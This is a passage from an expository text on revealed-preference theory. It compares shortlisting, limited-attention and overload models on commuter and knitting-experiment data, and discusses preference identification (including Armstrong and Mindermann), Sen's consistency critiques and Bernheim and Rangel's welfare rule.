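Her picks from pairs run in a circle, so no transitive ranking fits them, yet she follows a sensible routine.

Shortlisting can't explain every pattern of choice. Manzini and Mariotti prove that when an agent picks one option from every menu, her picks fit the model exactly when they satisfy two conditions. The first is Sen's gamma, which requires that an option picked from each of two menus also be picked from the combined menu. The second is a weaker form of the weak axiom. Under the second, if a diner takes steak when the only alternative is fish, and also when the menu adds a long list of pizzas, she doesn't take fish when it adds only some of those pizzas.

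Suppose the commuter instead takes y whenever just one other route is open, but takes x when all three are open. These choices violate gamma. She takes y from both pairs, so neither x nor z can eliminate it by either criterion, and y should survive both rounds on the full menu. Limited attention can explain her choices if she likes y best but overlooks it when all three routes are open.

Even when shortlisting fits, the observer has to decide which criterion is the evaluation, because the same two criteria in the same order can describe an agent that satisfies compatibility or one that violates it. The commuter may care only about traffic and use length when traffic doesn't settle the choice. Her evaluation is then incomplete, and she satisfies compatibility because she never takes a route that she judges worse than another. But she may instead care about length and use traffic as a crude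 way to narrow the choice. She then violates compatibility, because she judges z better than y and still takes y when those two are open.

### Twenty-nine explanations of four picks

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, use the same four picks to show how many explanations such a record allows. Besides shortlisting and limited attention, they consider Lleras and colleagues' (2017) model of *overload*. An overloaded agent also picks the best of what it considers, but under a different condition: if it considers an option on a large menu, it also considers that option on any smaller menu that contains it. For example, a shopper who spots a product on a crowded shelf would also spot it on an emptier one.

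Akgün and Gerasimou list every version of each model that produces the four picks.

| Model | Versions that fit | What they agree on | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 12 | y beats z by the first criterion, and z beats x by the second | How the second criterion ranks y against x and z, if it does |
| Limited attention | 11 | x is better than y | Whether z is best, in the middle or worst |
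| Overload | 6 | z is better than x | Whether y is best, in the middle or worst |

Under limited attention, closing y changes the commuter's route from x to z, so x is better than y. Under overload, she considered x when all three routes were open, so she also considered it when y was closed. She took z then, so z is better than x.

Of the six strict rankings of three routes, all but y, x, z (from best to worst) fit at least one of the two attention models. Only z, x, y fits both. Under that ranking, the commuter likes z best but fails to consider it whenever y is open. Her picks also match those of the shortlister in the earlier example, who eliminates z because y has less traffic. The observer can't tell from the picks whether she overlooked z or rejected it. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice can likewise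 be rewritten as special cases of limited attention.

### Fit and identification among knitters

Listing every version of a model soon becomes impractical. With four options, there are about 630 million ways to combine a strict ranking with a set of considered options for each menu. Akgün and Gerasimou use *constraint programming*, in which the researcher describes the unknown relations and the conditions they must meet, and a solver rules out whole families of candidates before it searches the rest. For example, the commuter takes x when all three routes are open, so the solver can discard every first criterion by which y or z would eliminate x. When no version of a model fits all of a person's picks, the solver finds the model's Houtman-Maks score.

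The data come from two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people picked a knitted dress from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more dresses, drawn from a set of four. In the other, 336 people picked from menus drawn from a set of five ponchos, and saw 16 of the 26 possible menus, all except those with three options. Everyone received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn in a colour they had chosen.

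A complete strict ranking fitted the picks of 70% of people in the dress experiment and 50% in the poncho experiment. Akgün and Gerasimou tested the other models on the remaining 82 and 167 people, respectively. They also tested the models on 10,000 simulated people per experiment who picked at random, to see how easily each model fits by chance.

| Model | Dresses: people fitted | Dresses: random choosers fitted | Ponchos: people fitted | Ponchos: random choosers fitted |
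|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overload | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

Limited attention fits best, but the fact that it fits everyone in the poncho experiment is not evidence for it, because it also fits every random chooser. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the missing menus. The model only restricts what happens when a single unnoticed option is removed, and the only observed menus that differ by one option are the full set and the menus of four. For the unobserved menus, we can assume whatever pattern of attention is needed to explain the choices. Shortlisting fits few people, but it hardly ever fits a random chooser, so a fit is more informative.

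Many versions of a model usually fit the same person. For people whose dress choices fitted a model, the average number of versions that fitted was 1,932 for limited attention, 664 for overload and 768 for shortlisting. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce these numbers by preferring the versions closest to ordinary maximisation. They drop a version of an attention model if, in another version with the same ranking, the person considers all the same options and more. Similarly, for shortlisting they favour more complete criteria. This leaves an average of about 8 versions of limited attention, 11 of overload and 32 of shortlisting.

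In the attention models, the reduction never eliminates a ranking, because it compares only versions that share the same ranking. It cuts the commuter's 11 limited-attention versions to three, one for each ranking that fitted before. Limited attention still rules out most rankings for a typical person in this group, whose eight versions can contain at most eight of the 24 strict rankings of four dresses. For two people, only one version remained.

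The alternative is to assume that these people have a complete ranking and sometimes make mistakes. An average of about 1.5 rankings per person then gave the best approximate fit, almost always with one or two picks counted as errors. Most of these approximate fits, 68% for the dresses and 80% for the ponchos, were closer than random choosers were likely to achieve. None of the limited-attention or overload fits met that standard. Akgün and Gerasimou write that a model that fits perfectly may give poor identification.

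The rankings inferred by allowing for errors may not be right, because the observer gets almost a single answer by assuming that people considered every garment and that the picks which don't fit are slips. The rankings of people who chose consistently also depend on the assumption that they considered every garment. Without it, a person with consistent picks from all the dress menus could hold any of the 24 rankings. But the assumption is plausible here, since it's hard to see why anyone would overlook one dress among four.

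Richer data can replace some of these assumptions. For people who share the same preferences, *Attention Overload* (2021) uses choice frequencies to characterise all the rankings compatible with their choices. If preferences differ but the observer knows the order in which people saw the options, as with search results, the paper gives conditions for recovering how they would have chosen if they had considered every option.

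### Choosing the simplest explanation

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't identify an agent's preferences by taking the simplest of the explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. The paper splits behaviour into a *reward function*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Every reward function fits every behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Some of the pairs that fit are degenerate. The agent may value nothing and behave as it does anyway. It may value doing exactly what it does and take the most rewarding action each time. Or it may assign a penalty to everything it does and take the least rewarding action each time.

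Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, and in a reasonable programming language a little extra code turns the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. So no explanation can be much simpler than these pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite of what it seemed to want. Compatibility rules out this reversed agent, but not the agent that values nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than degenerate ones, because sensible ones have to describe human biases in detail. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are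 likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts from a planner with only random errors and adapts it to fit systematic ones.

### Good reasons to choose differently

Economists had already debated whether observers can do without such assumptions. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

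Sen's best-known example concerns table manners. A dinner guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Her choices violate alpha and the weak axiom, because she picks an apple over nothing from the larger menu and nothing over the same apple from the smaller one. She chooses this way deliberately, because she would like an apple, but not if taking it leaves none for anyone else.

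In another of Sen's examples, the menu carries information. A person would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because they would learn something about the host from the offer.

The apple example also shows that assuming limited attention can mislead an observer. When one of the two apples is removed, the guest switches from taking the other apple to taking nothing. By the rule for reversals, she must prefer the apple she took to the one she left, even if the two are identical. In the tea example, the rule gives an acceptable answer by luck. Removing the cocaine changes the person's choice from staying at home to having tea, so the rule implies that the person prefers staying at home to taking cocaine, which is true.

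Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, reply that such choices may look inconsistent only because the model omits something the person cares about. Their example is a modest person who won't take the largest piece of cake. They suggest describing each option as a piece of cake together with the pieces left for others. Likewise, taking an apple and leaving one behind is a different option from taking the last apple, so the guest has not reversed any preference.

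This reply works when the observer knows what to include in the description of an option. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if the description included every feature of the situation, each option would be available in only one situation. No two choices could then conflict, and no choice would be a guide to any other.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original options and add a list of what the norm forbids on each menu. The dinner guest's list has one entry, taking the apple when it is the last one. A relation rationalises her choices if what she picks from each menu is best among the options the norm allows. Bossert and Suzumura adapt Richter's conditions to this definition, so an observer who knows the norm can still test whether a ranking fits her choices.

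They place almost no restriction on the norm, except that it must leave at least one option on every menu. An observer who could invent the norm after seeing the choices could therefore explain any of them by supposing that it forbids everything the agent didn't pick. Unrestricted attention has the same problem. Both replies make Sen's examples compatible with a stable ranking, but both rely on the observer knowing what the guest cares about, which Sen said would be necessary. The observer could look for evidence of what she cares about, for example by seeing whether she takes the last apple when she dines alone.

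### A cautious rule for welfare

Bernheim and Rangel's choice-based approach to welfare needs no theory of how people choose. Roughly, it counts x as better than y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. When choices conflict, it leaves x and y unranked.

The commuter never takes y when x is open, so the rule ranks x above y. It also ranks y above z, because she never takes z when y is open. It doesn't rank x and z, because she takes z when only those two are open and x when all three are.

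The resulting relation isn't transitive, but it can't contain a cycle if the record covers every finite menu, because the agent would then have nothing to choose from a menu of just the options in that cycle. A planner can therefore always find an option on a finite menu that no other option there beats. Bernheim and Rangel add that no other criterion ranks more pairs without ever overruling a choice.

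The rule also applies when choices depend on timing, defaults or presentation. Suppose someone picks x over y when choosing on the day but y over x when choosing a day ahead. Some would trust the earlier choice because it's free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it's near. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices alone don't show which view is right, so the rule leaves x and y unranked. An analyst who has independent grounds for ignoring one of the choices can exclude it before applying the rule.

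This relation can leave two options unranked even when the agent ranks them. For example, the rule leaves x and z unranked for the commuter even if she has a complete ranking and limited attention. The relation can also be complete when the agent's evaluation is incomplete, because the rule uses only choices and so cannot distinguish a fixed habit from a judgement.

The rule can also give the wrong answer. In an example by Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper ranks four products from best to worst as t, x, z, y, but visits only the first aisle of the supermarket, which has room for two products. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them, never puts x in the same aisle as y because their boxes are too big to fit together, and adds t only if there is still room.

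| Products on sale | In the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

She never buys x when y is in stock, because x is then in the second aisle. Since she sometimes buys y when x is in stock, the cautious rule ranks y above x, although she prefers x. An observer who assumes limited attention correctly infers that she prefers x to y. When y sells out, she switches from z to x, which reveals that she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, she switches from x to t, which reveals that she prefers x to z, and therefore to y.

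Bernheim and Rangel respond by excluding choices in which the person was mistaken about what was on offer. But to do this, the analyst has to know that she never visits the second aisle, and the rule was supposed to work without knowledge of how she chooses. In the rule's defence, *Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that the alternatives rely on assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. With the dinner guest, for example, assuming limited attention leads the observer to a false conclusion about the two apples, whereas the cautious rule only fails to rank having an apple against having nothing.

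Inferences from reversals often leave many pairs unranked. In *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, Masatlioglu and Nakajima suggest ranking those pairs by the person's choices, as long as this doesn't contradict what the reversals reveal. In the supermarket, the observer would keep x above y. For the commuter, the only reversal puts x above y, and an observer who then used the cautious rule to add y above z would get the ranking x, y, z. But her picks are just as consistent with limited attention if z is in the middle or at the top.
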